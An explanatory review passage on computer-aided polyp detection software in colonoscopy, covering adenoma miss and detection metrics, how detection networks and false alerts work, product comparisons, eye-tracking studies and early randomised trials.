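# Computer-Aided Detection of Adenomas During Colonoscopy: Effects on Detection and Miss Rates

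## What an adenoma is, how colonoscopies miss them, and how detection is measured

Computer-aided detection (CADe) is software that analyses live video from inside the bowel during a colonoscopy and marks suspected polyps on the monitor. The endoscopist, the clinician who steers the instrument, decides whether each marked spot is a polyp and what to do about it. Separate software, called computer-aided diagnosis (CADx), predicts the type of a polyp that has already been found. CADe exists because colonoscopy, the standard examination for finding and removing growths that can turn into bowel cancer, misses many of them. *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (Ahmed, Le Breton and Berzin, 2026) counts more than 40 randomised trials in which the software raised polyp detection, but adds that results from routine practice have varied more.

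### The examination

The patient first empties the bowel with a strong laxative. The endoscopist then passes a colonoscope, a flexible tube with a light and a camera at its tip, through the rectum and along the whole colon to the caecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins. The endoscopist does most of the searching while withdrawing the colonoscope, keeping the bowel inflated, rinsing away residue and looking behind each of the haustral folds, the ridges that ring the colon wall. *Split doses versus whole dose bowel preparation using polyethylene glycol for colonoscopy*, a report of a Lebanese trial, gives 6 to 8 minutes as the minimum time for a proper withdrawal.

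Endoscopists usually remove polyps during the colonoscopy, using instruments passed through a channel in the colonoscope. A pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope, and a polyp is counted as an adenoma only after the pathologist confirms that it is one.

### Which growths matter

A polyp is any growth that projects from the bowel lining, and many polyps are harmless. An adenoma is a benign growth of the lining that can develop into cancer. Most adenomas never do, but most bowel cancers start as one. *One in three adenomas could be missed by white-light colonoscopy* (Jahn and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at up to 90%. In the process, called the adenoma–carcinoma sequence, mutations build up in genes that drive or restrain cell growth, and over time the adenoma may become malignant. Removing it should interrupt the sequence, which is why colonoscopy can prevent cancer as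 well as find it.

Adenomas vary widely in how much concern they raise. Advanced adenomas, the most concerning, measure 10 mm or more, have villous structure (finger-like projections of tissue), or show high-grade dysplasia, meaning that their cells already look markedly abnormal. Diminutive polyps, which measure 5 mm or less, raise the least concern.

Sessile serrated lesions are also precancerous, but they are not adenomas, and none of the rates below count them as such. They are flat and pale. *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance*, a review of follow-up after polyp removal, reports that endoscopists often miss them because they are flat, have indistinct borders and are often covered by a cap of mucus. Deliwala (2024), a summary of the American quality standards in *Task Force on Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*, lists four visual clues: a clouded surface, indistinct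 borders, an irregular shape and dark spots inside the crypts, the tiny pits of the bowel lining. An endoscopist needs two of the four to identify the lesion, and none of them stands out on a moving image.

The evidence that removing adenomas protects against bowel cancer is old and fairly strong, though observational. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (Antzoulas, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites long-term follow-up of the American National Polyp Study, which estimated that deaths from bowel cancer fell by 53% after removal of adenomas, over a median of 15.8 years. It also cites a case–control study in which people who had had a colonoscopy in the previous ten years had a 77% lower risk of the disease. People who have colonoscopies may be healthier than those who don't, so neither figure isolates the procedure's effect. The figures also don't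 show whether finding more adenomas, many of them tiny, prevents more cancers.

### Out of view, or on the screen and unnoticed

An endoscopist can miss a polyp because the camera never pointed at it. The camera on a standard colonoscope faces forward and has a viewing angle of 140 to 170 degrees, according to *Flexible Gastro-intestinal Endoscopy*, a review of the equipment. Anything on the far side of a fold or around the inside of a bend stays hidden unless the endoscopist steers the tip around to it. An endoscopist can also fail to notice a polyp that does appear on the monitor, perhaps for a second or two near the edge.

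Freedman, Blau and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Deficient Coverage in Colonoscopies*, point out that these failures are independent of each other and call for different software. CADe can only mark polyps that appear in the image, so even a perfect detector would miss every hidden adenoma. Freedman and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a program that estimates depth from the ordinary video, calculates what fraction of each stretch of bowel the camera has covered, and can prompt the endoscopist to go back. On 561 synthetic sequences, where the true coverage was known, its error was 2.4 times smaller than that of physicians. On 301 real sequences, it agreed with experts 93% of the time.

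The share of the colon's lining that the camera misses is uncertain. *Colonoscopy 3D Video Dataset with Paired Depth from 2D-3D Registration* (2022) cites an analysis of recorded procedures that put it at about 10%. *C3VD-DEFCOL* (2026) cites 20%, and *RealSynCol* (2026) cites about 23%, from a study that used virtual colonoscopy (a reconstruction of the bowel from CT scans). All three figures are second-hand and come from papers about 3D reconstruction, and a larger gap would help justify that research.

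An eye-tracking experiment suggests that when people miss a polyp that is visible on screen, they have often looked at it without recognising it. In *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023) showed seven trainees and four medical students still images containing 25 polyps. Participants viewed each image for 12 seconds while a device recorded their gaze, then had 10 seconds to mark anything suspicious. Their gaze had rested on the polyp in 65.6% of misses. The share was 73% among trainees and 55% among students, which suggests that early training teaches people where to look sooner than it teaches them to recognise polyps.

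The result is limited because no experienced endoscopists took part and the images were deliberately hard, taken from the moment an expert had only just spotted the polyp. But it is relevant to what an on-screen marker can do. A marker can draw an endoscopist's eye to a polyp they never looked at, but if they saw the polyp and dismissed it, the marker helps only if they are willing to reconsider.

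Trials of special lighting offer further, less direct evidence on whether missed polyps were hidden or just unnoticed. Narrow-band imaging restricts the light to certain wavelengths so that abnormal tissue stands out better, but it does not widen the view. *Narrow-band imaging may lower serrated lesion miss rate* (GI & Hepatology News) reports a large multicentre randomised trial in which it cut the miss rate for sessile serrated lesions by more than half compared with ordinary white light. Unless the endoscopists also inspected more carefully under the new light, many of the lesions missed under white light must have been in view. *Impact of linked color imaging on the proximal adenoma miss rate* (Karsenti) reports a different result for a related technique, linked colour imaging. In this French trial of 686 patients, called COCORICO, about 30% of adenomas in the proximal (right-hand) colon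 were missed with either kind of light, though the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. The share of missed polyps that were in view therefore remains unsettled, and that share sets the upper limit on what CADe can achieve.

### How often endoscopists miss adenomas

Nobody can count missed adenomas from a single examination. Researchers therefore run tandem trials, in which each patient has two colonoscopies in succession, and calculate the adenoma miss rate (AMR):

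**AMR = adenomas found only on the second examination ÷ (adenomas found on the first + adenomas found only on the second)**

The denominator of the adenoma miss rate (AMR) leaves out adenomas that both examinations missed, so AMR tends to understate the true miss rate. Suppose a group of patients has 100 adenomas and each examination misses 30% of those it could find. The first finds 70, the second finds 21 of the remaining 30, and both miss the last 9. The measured AMR is 21/91, or 23%, although the true miss rate is 30%. If the second examination missed only 15%, it would find 25.5 of the 30 on average, and the measured AMR of the same first examination would rise to about 27%. An adenoma hidden behind a fold during the first examination is also likely to be hidden during the second, which makes the shortfall larger than this arithmetic implies.

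Published estimates of the miss rate have risen. An early pooled analysis of six studies and 465 patients put it at 22%, which *Trial protocol for COLO‐DETECT*, the plan for a British trial of CADe, correctly gives as the rate for polyps of all types. A much larger analysis, of 43 publications and more than 15,000 tandem procedures, found rates of 26% for adenomas and 9% for advanced adenomas. It is the source of the common statement that colonoscopy misses about a quarter of adenomas. Jahn and colleagues later pooled 16 randomised tandem trials with 4,101 participants and found a rate of 34% (95% confidence interval 30 to 38%).

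They attribute the gap from the 22% figure partly to the older analysis having mixed techniques, whereas they isolated examinations under ordinary white light. The arithmetic above probably contributes too. In the trials they selected, the examination that followed white light used a newer aid (a device for seeing behind folds, enhanced imaging or CADe), and a more sensitive second examination finds more missed adenomas. The same endoscopist did both examinations in nearly all of these trials, which can bias the count.

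Jahn and colleagues broke the rate down by type of adenoma:

| Adenomas | Pooled miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 mm | 36% | 33–40% |
| 6–9 mm | 27% | 20–36% |
| 10 mm or more | 12% | 7–20% |
| Non-advanced | 42% | 38–45% |
| Advanced | 21% | 14–29% |
| Polypoid (raised) | 27% | 20–36% |
| Flat | 50% | 36–64% |
| Proximal colon | 36% | 30–42% |
| Distal colon | 36% | 31–40% |

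As expected, smaller adenomas are missed more often. The 12% miss rate for large adenomas is concerning because the early analysis had put it at 2%, which led many gastroenterologists to believe that colonoscopy hardly ever misses large adenomas. The last two rows go against the common belief, repeated by Antzoulas and colleagues, for instance, that endoscopists miss right-sided lesions more often. *Right-Sided Location Not Associated With Missed Colorectal Adenomas in an Individual-Level Reanalysis* (2019), which used patient data from eight randomised trials, also found no association between an adenoma's location and whether it was missed. The belief may hold better for serrated lesions, which these analyses do not cover.

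Miss rates in the individual pooled trials ranged from 15% to 48%, so the average doesn't describe any particular clinic. Bowel preparation and the endoscopist's experience each account for some of the variation. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Bowel Preparation on Adenoma Detection* reports miss rates of 27% to 56% in repeat-colonoscopy studies where the bowel was poorly or only fairly clean at the first examination. *Establishment and evaluation of a nomogram predicting risks of missed diagnoses*, a study of 699 patients, found that the unadjusted odds of a missed polyp were about two and a half times as high with an endoscopist who had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies as with one who had done 1,000 or more.

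Some papers use "adenoma miss rate" for the share of *patients* with a missed adenoma rather than the share of adenomas missed, and the two rates can differ a lot in the same data. *Clinical characteristics of colorectal flat adenoma and the risk factors* looked back at people who had had repeated colonoscopies and found an overall miss rate of 17.7% per adenoma and 25.2% per patient. *Association Between Longer Cecal Intubation Time and Detection and Miss Rate* also uses a per-patient definition, and it counts misses from follow-up examinations that could come much later. Neither paper's figures are comparable with a tandem AMR.

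### Detection rates and the benchmarks

Two colonoscopies per patient is no way to run a clinic, so everyday quality control relies on a simpler measure, the adenoma detection rate (ADR):

**ADR = colonoscopies with at least one confirmed adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies**

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) can be calculated from a clinic's own records, and a low ADR is associated with more cancers in the years after colonoscopy. *Developments in Screening Tests and Strategies for Colorectal Cancer* gives a range from 7% to 44% depending on the endoscopist. Some of that variation reflects differences in patients. Older people and men have more adenomas, so an endoscopist whose patients are older and mostly male will have a higher ADR without being more skilled. But differences in patients are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap, and computer-aided detection, which isn't subject to fatigue, seems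 most attractive for endoscopists at the lower end.

In 2024, the American College of Gastroenterology (ACG) and the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy raised their shared minimum adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 25% to 35% overall, with minimums of 40% in men and 30% in women. The Hospitalist quotes the task force as recommending that endoscopists below 35% "undertake remedial measures". The ten-point rise overstates how much stricter the standard became, because the task force also changed which patients count. The rate now includes colonoscopies for screening, follow-up of earlier polyps and investigation of symptoms, from the age of 45 (ACG, 2024). People with earlier polyps tend to grow more of them, which raises the rate.

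The definition excludes patients who come after a positive result on another screening test, such as the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which detects hidden blood in stool. Adenomas are much more common in that group, so a trial among FIT-positive patients can report an ADR well above 35% in both arms even if the endoscopists are not exceptional. Under the same standards, endoscopists should reach the caecum in at least 95% of examinations and find sessile serrated lesions in at least 6% of patients.

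ADR has an obvious weakness. Once the endoscopist has found one adenoma, the patient counts, and a second or a fifth adenoma changes nothing. Adenomas per colonoscopy (APC) repairs that:

**APC = all confirmed adenomas ÷ all colonoscopies**

APC also has a limitation, because it averages a count that varies widely between patients. Ten adenomas in one patient raise it as much as one adenoma in each of ten patients, although in the second case ten people had an adenoma removed. *Case mix adjusted mean number of polyps per 100 procedures* (Catlow, 2025) responds to criticism of ADR with another count, which also adjusts for the kind of patients an endoscopist sees. In ADR, APC and AMR, a 2 mm adenoma counts the same as a 20 mm one, so a technique that increases detection only of tiny adenomas can improve all three.

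### Why halving the misses barely moves ADR

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 have no adenomas, 25 have one, 15 have two and 10 have four, for a total of 95 adenomas. The endoscopist misses each adenoma with probability *m*, independently of the others. A patient with *k* adenomas counts toward ADR if the endoscopist finds at least one, which has probability 1 − *m*^*k*. The table gives the expected number of patients who count toward ADR when *m* is 30% and when an improvement lowers it to 15%.

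| Adenomas per patient | Patients | Counted at 30% missed | Counted at 15% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 17.50 | 21.25 |
| 2 | 15 | 13.65 | 14.66 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.92 | 9.99 |
| ADR | | 41.1% | 45.9% |

The endoscopist now misses half as many adenomas, but ADR has risen by less than five percentage points. At the higher miss rate, the endoscopist already found at least one adenoma in nearly all the patients with four, so finding more of their adenomas could barely raise ADR. More than three quarters of the rise comes from patients with a single adenoma, for whom missing it means that no adenoma is detected. ADR could not have risen above 50%, because only 50 patients had an adenoma.

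Adenomas per colonoscopy (APC) increases more than the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Across 100 colonoscopies, the expected number of adenomas found rises from 66.5 to 80.75, so APC rises from about 0.67 to 0.81. The roughly 14 additional adenomas all count toward APC, but they add only about 5 patients to the number with at least one adenoma detected, which is what ADR measures.

At the starting ADR of 41%, well above the American benchmark, this endoscopist still misses more than 28 adenomas and tells about 9 of the 50 patients with adenomas that they have none. That 18% happens to match the pooled figure from Jahn and colleagues for patients with adenomas in whom the examination found none. The model overstates how well patients with several adenomas are protected, because real misses cluster when a badly cleaned bowel hides every adenoma in it.

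### Percentage points and relative change

The example also shows that the same improvement can be reported correctly in several ways. ADR rose from 41.1% to 45.9%, an absolute increase of 4.8 percentage points, or about 5 more patients in every 100. The relative increase is 12%, because 45.9 divided by 41.1 is 1.12. The relative increase in APC is 21%, and the miss rate fell by 15 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms.

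The same absolute increase is a larger relative increase when the starting rate is low. A rise from 10% to 15% and a rise from 40% to 45% each add 5 patients per 100, but the first is a 50% increase and the second 12.5%. Trial reports often give ratios instead. A risk ratio of 1.12 means the same as a 12% relative increase. An odds ratio compares the odds, which are the number of patients with a detected adenoma divided by the number without, and it is further from 1 than the risk ratio when the finding is common. In the worked example the odds ratio is 1.22, so reading it as "22% more patients" makes the increase seem nearly twice as large as it is.

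Published reviews can also mislabel percentage-point differences as percentages. In a single sentence, Antzoulas and colleagues describe one trial's gain as "+14.4 percentage points" and the next trial's, from 45.3% to 53.6%, as a "+8.3% improvement". The second gain is also in percentage points, and the relative increase is 18%. A reader who took "8.3%" to be relative would calculate an assisted ADR of 49% instead of 53.6%. The safest approach with any of these trials is to find the two rates and subtract one from the other.

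## How a detection system works and how it performs on recorded video

On recorded colonoscopies, the leading computer-aided detection (CADe) systems mark nearly every polyp that endoscopists have found, usually sooner than a person watching the same video. They also mark many folds and bubbles. In the one laboratory experiment that timed people with and without the software's on-screen boxes, the boxes didn't make them faster.

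### From video frame to box

Colonoscopy video runs at 50 to 60 frames a second, according to *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* (Cherubini and Ngo Dinh, 2023). Cherubini and Ngo Dinh both work for Cosmo Intelligent Medical Devices, the Irish company that makes GI Genius, and the paper describes that product in unusual detail.

The software treats each frame as a grid of pixels, each recorded as three numbers for red, green and blue. It feeds these numbers to a convolutional neural network, the kind of program used in most medical image analysis. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and calculates a weighted sum of the pixel values at every position. A filter with suitable weights can give high values along edges. The next layer applies its own filters to those results, and after many layers the output reflects larger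 patterns, such as a rounded bump with a shadow on one side. The final layers produce candidate boxes, each with a position, a size and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the region more closely resembles the polyps in the training data, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80% of such boxes contain a polyp.

The software then discards every candidate below a threshold. A lower threshold lets through more real polyps but also more false alerts. Many systems also check successive frames and draw a box only when a candidate persists. This check removes brief false candidates better than persistent ones. False candidates that appeared at random in 1% of frames would appear in three consecutive frames only one time in a million, but a fold that resembles a polyp in one frame still resembles it in the next. Each extra frame required also delays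 the box around a real polyp.

An endoscopist steers by the live video, so processing must not delay it. GI Genius splits the incoming video into two copies. One goes straight to the monitor with a delay of 1.52 microseconds. The network processes the other, which takes about 10 milliseconds per frame in version 3, and any detection is marked with a green box over the next frame. *Trial protocol for COLO‐DETECT* also mentions an optional sound whose volume the endoscopist can adjust.

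### The recordings behind GI Genius

Cosmo took its training and test videos from a clinical trial of methylene blue tablets, which stain the bowel lining. The trial had recorded whole colonoscopies in high definition, some with the dye and some without. The company used videos from 568 of the 718 patients for training and tuning, and kept those from the other 150 for testing. The videos contained more than 13 million frames in total.

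Specialists drew a box around every polyp they could see in each frame. During training, the computer compares the network's boxes with the specialists' and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the filter weights to reduce the difference. A polyp that neither the endoscopist nor the specialists noticed counts as normal bowel, so training makes the network less likely to mark it.

The patients were 92% white, and only six of the 718 were Asian. All had come for screening or for follow-up of earlier polyps. *The brave new world of artificial intelligence*, an interview about the product, describes the endoscopists in the trial as the best the company could find. Their skill should have meant that more of the difficult polyps were recorded, but it may also have made the video steadier and the views cleaner than in an ordinary clinic.

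### Counting the polyps it marks

Developers measure sensitivity, the share of real polyps that the software marks, in two ways:

**Per-frame sensitivity = frames in which the software boxes a polyp ÷ frames in which that polyp is visible**

**Per-lesion sensitivity = polyps boxed in at least one frame ÷ all polyps**

A polyp that stays on screen for 4 seconds at 50 frames a second appears in 200 frames. If a system draws a box around it in 100 of those frames, the per-frame sensitivity is 50%, but the polyp counts as detected for per-lesion sensitivity. It would count even if the box appeared in only one frame, for a fiftieth of a second, which an endoscopist would probably not notice.

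By the lenient per-lesion definition, version 1 of GI Genius found 99.7% of the 338 polyps in the held-back videos, and version 2 found all of them. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh rightly prefer the stricter test of whether the box appears by the time a human would have spotted the polyp. Five expert endoscopists watched the clips and recorded when they first saw each polyp. Version 1 matched or beat their average time for 82.0% of polyps, and version 2 did so for 86.5%.

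Even the stricter test included only polyps that endoscopists had found, because they had removed all 338 during the original colonoscopies. The clinical case for the software depends on it detecting polyps that endoscopists miss, and recordings like these contain few labelled examples of them.

### How a small error rate becomes a hundred alerts

A ten-minute withdrawal contains 15,000 frames at 25 frames a second and 30,000 at 50 frames a second. Software that draws a false box in 1% of frames would do so in 150 frames at the lower rate and 300 at the higher. Those 300 frames could be 300 separate flashes, 30 boxes lasting a fifth of a second each, or one box lasting six seconds. An endoscopist can't tell from the per-frame rate which of these to expect.

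Cosmo reported false boxes in fewer than 1% of frames for version 1. It also counted separate false alerts, treating repeated boxes on the same spot as one, and sorted them by how long they lasted. These are the averages per patient in the 150 test videos:

| Duration of false alert | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 seconds | 146.4 | 106.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 second | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 2.7 | 3.0 |
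| 2 seconds or more | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| All | 156.3 | 116.9 |

Version 2 produces 117 false alerts per examination when alerts of any duration are counted. The number falls to about 11 when only alerts lasting at least half a second are counted, about 5 with a minimum of one second, and about 2 with a minimum of two seconds.

In *Benchmarking definitions of false-positive alerts during computer-aided polyp detection in colonoscopy*, Holzwanger, Bilal and colleagues (2020) ran a different system, made by the Chinese company Wision AI, on 62 recorded colonoscopies and timed the false alerts with a stopwatch. The number of false alerts depended heavily on how long an alert had to last to be counted. Of 1,635 false alerts, 1,498 lasted less than half a second, and only 3 lasted two seconds or more. Folds caused 92% of the false alerts. The paper labels 111 alerts as lasting half a second or longer,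 but the duration groups add up to 1,635, so these 111 must have lasted between half a second and one second.

The same paper reports specificity, normally the share of polyp-free cases that a test correctly identifies as negative, as 93.2% at the half-second threshold and 99.8% at two seconds. Each figure equals one minus the group's share of all 1,635 false alerts. This calculation counts the remaining false alerts as correct negatives, so the figures don't measure how likely the software is to leave normal bowel unmarked.

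Holzwanger and colleagues recommend the two-second threshold because an endoscopist can usually rinse away a bubble or inflate the bowel enough to flatten a fold in that time. The threshold is sensible for counting alerts that need a decision, but building the same delay into the software would be a mistake because a real polyp may cross the screen in less than two seconds.

The number of false alerts varies even more between published trials. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, a review, found averages of 0.07 to 0.2 per colonoscopy in some reports and 26 to 27 in studies designed to count them, although one of those studies used videos from a trial that had itself reported a low count. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps* reports 0.35 per colonoscopy, but its 52 false alerts include alerts for four ulcers, a cyst and four growths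 beneath the lining, which an endoscopist might well want to look at. Such figures are very little help in judging which system gives fewer false alerts.

Most false alerts take almost no time, though their effect on attention is harder to measure. *Comparing the number and relevance of false activations* (Anderloni, 2022) reports about 25 false alerts per colonoscopy with each of two approved systems. Endoscopists spent an average of 0.2 seconds on each, or about five seconds per examination, and fewer than two per examination needed a closer look.

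### Products, versions and head-to-head tests

GI Genius, which Medtronic sells, received European clearance in 2019. In April 2021 it became the first CADe system for colonoscopy that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised, through the "de novo" route for devices with no approved predecessor. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy* lists its main competitors as Endo-AID from Olympus, CAD EYE from Fujifilm, Discovery from Pentax and EndoBRAIN from Cybernet.

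Detection software can change while keeping the same product name. Cosmo released version 2 of GI Genius, trained on more data, in Europe in 2020. In 2021, version 3 added a function that predicts polyp type. Two trials of GI Genius may therefore have tested different versions.

*Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* (Troya, Sudarevic and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GI Genius, both settings of Endo-AID, and EndoMind, a free system developed in a public hospital, on the same 101 colonoscopy videos. The videos came from two German hospitals and contained 93 polyps.

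| System | Polyps marked, of 93 | Per-frame sensitivity | Frames with a false box | Mean time to first box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI Genius, version 1 | 93 | 51% | 2.75% | 1.5 s |
| GI Genius, version 2 | 92 | 68% | 3.80% | 0.6 s |
| Endo-AID, type A | 93 | 66% | 2.52% | 0.7 s |
| Endo-AID, type B | 92 | 53% | 0.63% | 1.3 s |
| EndoMind | 93 | 60% | 3.69% | 1.1 s |

The systems have similar per-lesion sensitivity but differ a lot in the other columns. The update to GI Genius cut the average wait for a box by more than half. It also raised the number of false frames by 38%, although Cosmo found that version 2 gives fewer false alerts. These findings can both be true because alerts vary in length. In Cosmo's count, version 2 removed many of the brief flashes but produced more long alerts, and a two-second alert fills as many frames as a hundred single-frame flashes. For version 1, the German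 team's rate of 2.75% is well above the maker's "less than 1%". Different videos and different rules about which frames to exclude may explain some of that gap.

Endo-AID lets the endoscopist choose between its settings. Type B produced a quarter as many false-positive frames as type A, but it took longer to draw its first box around a polyp and missed one polyp, which was on screen for only 0.87 seconds and which the endoscopist had also missed. The polyp that GI Genius version 2 missed is more worrying, because it was a flat sessile serrated lesion that stayed in view for more than ten seconds. Missing it would have delayed the patient's next colonoscopy by seven years.

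*A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* (Papachrysos, Smedsrud and colleagues, 2025) tested five endoscopists and six versions or settings of three detection systems on short clips from 300 colonoscopies in Oslo. The software marked between 84.9% and 98.7% of the polyps, while the endoscopists spotted between 65.3% and 81.9%. The median delay was 0.48 seconds for the software and 2.20 seconds for the endoscopists.

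Some of the researchers work for Augere Medical, which makes one of the three systems, PolypAid. Its two settings had the lowest sensitivity of the six, so the connection doesn't seem to have biased that result in its favour, although its "balanced" setting also had the fewest false frames. The comparison with humans probably favours the software a little, because the reference list consisted of polyps that the original endoscopist had found or that at least one system had marked and experts then confirmed. A polyp that only one of the five viewers spotted would apparently not have been included.

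The two comparisons gave opposite results on which system raises more false alerts. Endo-AID type A produced fewer false frames than either version of GI Genius on the German videos, but more on the Norwegian ones (5.6%, against 4.1% and 4.4%). A hospital choosing between them on this measure would do better to test both on its own recordings. Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, compare systems by pooling studies instead, so their results also reflect differences between patients and endoscopists.

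### New hospitals, other endoscopes and unusual polyps

Image-recognition software often performs worse on data that differ from its training data, a problem called domain shift. In *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*, El-Mosalamy, Balaha and colleagues (2026) list domain shift among the main barriers to clinical use and complain that many studies still rely on data from a single centre.

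The results are reassuring for detecting ordinary polyps at a new hospital. Holzwanger and colleagues used recordings from Costa Rica, in which the Chinese system marked all 95 polyps that the endoscopists had found. GI Genius did well in Germany and Norway. False alerts seem to depend more on local conditions. In Costa Rica, the average rose from 24 to 37 per colonoscopy when bowel preparation was fair or poor.

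Much less is known about other equipment. The German and Norwegian comparisons both used video from Olympus processors, and Papachrysos and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other manufacturers' equipment. Compatibility also limits what a hospital can use, because Endo-AID works only with one Olympus processor, the EVIS X1, and GI Genius can't process 4K video.

In the German study, median per-frame sensitivity across all five conditions was lowest for flat polyps, at 52%, compared with 81% for raised polyps without a stalk and 86% for polyps with one. The systems also boxed sessile serrated lesions in a smaller share of frames (averages of 38% to 57%) than adenomas (58% to 76%). The study included only 18 sessile serrated lesions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference was in the same direction for every system. Some of the polyps that the software detects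 least reliably are also among the hardest for people to detect.

### What people do with the boxes

A box that appears early is useful only if the endoscopist reacts to it. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) asked 21 endoscopy staff, about half of them novices, to watch 29 short clips while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Seventeen clips contained a polyp, and the other 12 contained only false alerts. Participants watched the clips once with the boxes from GI Genius and once without, three weeks apart, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

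The software took a median of 1.16 seconds to mark a polyp. Participants took 2.97 seconds without the boxes and 2.90 seconds with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Troya and colleagues suggest that the time people spent checking each box may have offset the software's faster detection. Participants also mistook normal bowel for a polyp more often with the boxes, in a median of six clips rather than four. In a real colonoscopy, some of those mistakes could lead to the removal of harmless tissue.

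The experiment couldn't have shown much gain in detection, because participants already found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps unaided and were watching short clips with no other tasks. An endoscopist who is also steering, rinsing and talking to a nurse has more to gain from a prompt.

The glasses also showed that with the boxes on, participants' eyes travelled about 6% less distance across all clips and 11% less across the clips without polyps. The investigators worry that people were waiting for a box instead of searching, which would be dangerous when the software misses something. They also raise the possibility of deskilling, which an experiment this short can't test. Less eye movement isn't always worse, though. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, an analysis of data from a randomised trial, links slower eye movements to finding more adenomas, including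 advanced ones. It suggests that people may fail to recognise a lesion unless their gaze rests on it for at least a tenth of a second.

Where endoscopists look seems to matter as well. In the Japanese EYE-SIGHT trial, the software tracked the endoscopist's gaze instead of looking for polyps. It played a high tone when they looked at the outer part of the screen and a low warning tone when they didn't. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, gives the results for 400 patients and 18 endoscopists. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with the tones and 39.2% without, and endoscopists found 1.34 adenomas per colonoscopy with the tones, compared with 0.95 without. Withdrawal took about the same time in both groups.

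The system divided the screen into 25 segments, 16 of which made up the outer area. Endoscopists in the control group spent only 26% of their viewing time on the outer area, and the tones raised that to 34%. Only endoscopists who had started below 26% improved, which fits the idea that the tones corrected a habit of staring at the centre. The improvement also suggests that many missed adenomas are on the screen but unnoticed, though endoscopists who look at the edges may also steer the colonoscope towards them. The endoscopists knew which patients were in which group. The trial found no increase in the detection of advanced adenomas or sessile serrated lesions.

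A CADe box at the edge of the screen might correct the same habit, unless the endoscopist dismisses it. To explain why assistance might bring no benefit in routine practice, Ladabaum (2023) suggests that some endoscopists dismissed correct boxes and others dismissed suspicious spots because no box appeared. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that another trial's investigators thought endoscopists might ignore small marked lesions that looked unimportant. Both explanations were offered after the fact, and neither account includes a count of dismissed polyps. They are plausible, though, because the earlier eye-tracking work found that people had looked directly at most of the polyps they missed.

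Frequent false alerts would make endoscopists more likely to dismiss alerts. In a survey at an American cancer centre, also reported by MDedge, 82% of endoscopists worried about too many false alerts and 59% found the system too distracting. They had switched it on in only half of their cases. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* provides more direct evidence because it tested products with different false-alert rates on patients. *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy*, a post about that study, reports an adenoma detection rate of 50.4% with the system that raised fewer false alerts, 43.4% with the one that raised more, and 44.3% with no system. The post attributes the difference to alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong. The two products may differ in other ways, but the result is a good reason not to choose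 a system on its sensitivity alone.

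## Randomised trials that found more adenomas with assistance

Most randomised trials of computer-aided detection (CADe) have found more adenomas with the software than without it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a 2023 review, reports a statistically significant increase in 10 of 15 trials. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports a later pooled analysis of 44 trials, in which the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. Most of the additional adenomas are small. It is harder to establish how much of the gain comes from the software itself and how much from endoscopists knowing it was on.

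### One examination per patient

The usual design is the parallel-group trial, in which investigators randomly assign each patient to colonoscopy with or without the software. An endoscopist examines each patient once, and the investigators compare ADR or adenomas per colonoscopy (APC) between the two groups, or arms.

Random assignment should spread older patients, men and people who have had polyps before evenly between the arms, so that neither arm has many more adenomas to find. The same endoscopists usually work in both arms, which removes differences in skill. Because each patient has a single colonoscopy, as in an ordinary clinic, the result is close to what a hospital would get by switching the software on. But a parallel-group trial can't measure how many adenomas either arm missed, because nobody examines the patients again. Chance can also leave one arm with more disease than the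 other. With 500 patients in each arm and a true adenoma detection rate of 30% in both, the measured rates would differ by more than 5.7 percentage points about one time in twenty.

A more serious weakness is that the endoscopist can see whether there are boxes on the screen. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a systematic review from 2026, reports that every included CADe trial was unblinded and that most raised some concern about bias. Endoscopists who hope the software works may search more carefully when it is on, or less carefully when it is off, and either would inflate the gain. Those who trust the software to catch what they overlook may instead search less carefully when it is on, which would shrink the gain. The reduced eye movement in Troya and colleagues' laboratory experiment suggests this may happen.

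The pathologists in the main trials didn't know which arm the tissue came from, so these biases couldn't have led them to label a harmless polyp an adenoma. An endoscopist's enthusiasm could change only the number of real adenomas sent to the laboratory.

### The first trials, in Sichuan and Italy

The first randomised trial of a deep-learning system ran at Sichuan Provincial People's Hospital in Chengdu from September 2017 to February 2018. Eight endoscopists, four of them juniors who had done between 100 and 500 colonoscopies, examined 1,058 patients. In the assisted arm, software from Wision AI drew boxes on a second monitor beside the main one. A sound prompted the endoscopist to look at it, and they had to check every marked spot. ADR was 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it, and APC was 0.53 compared with 0.31.

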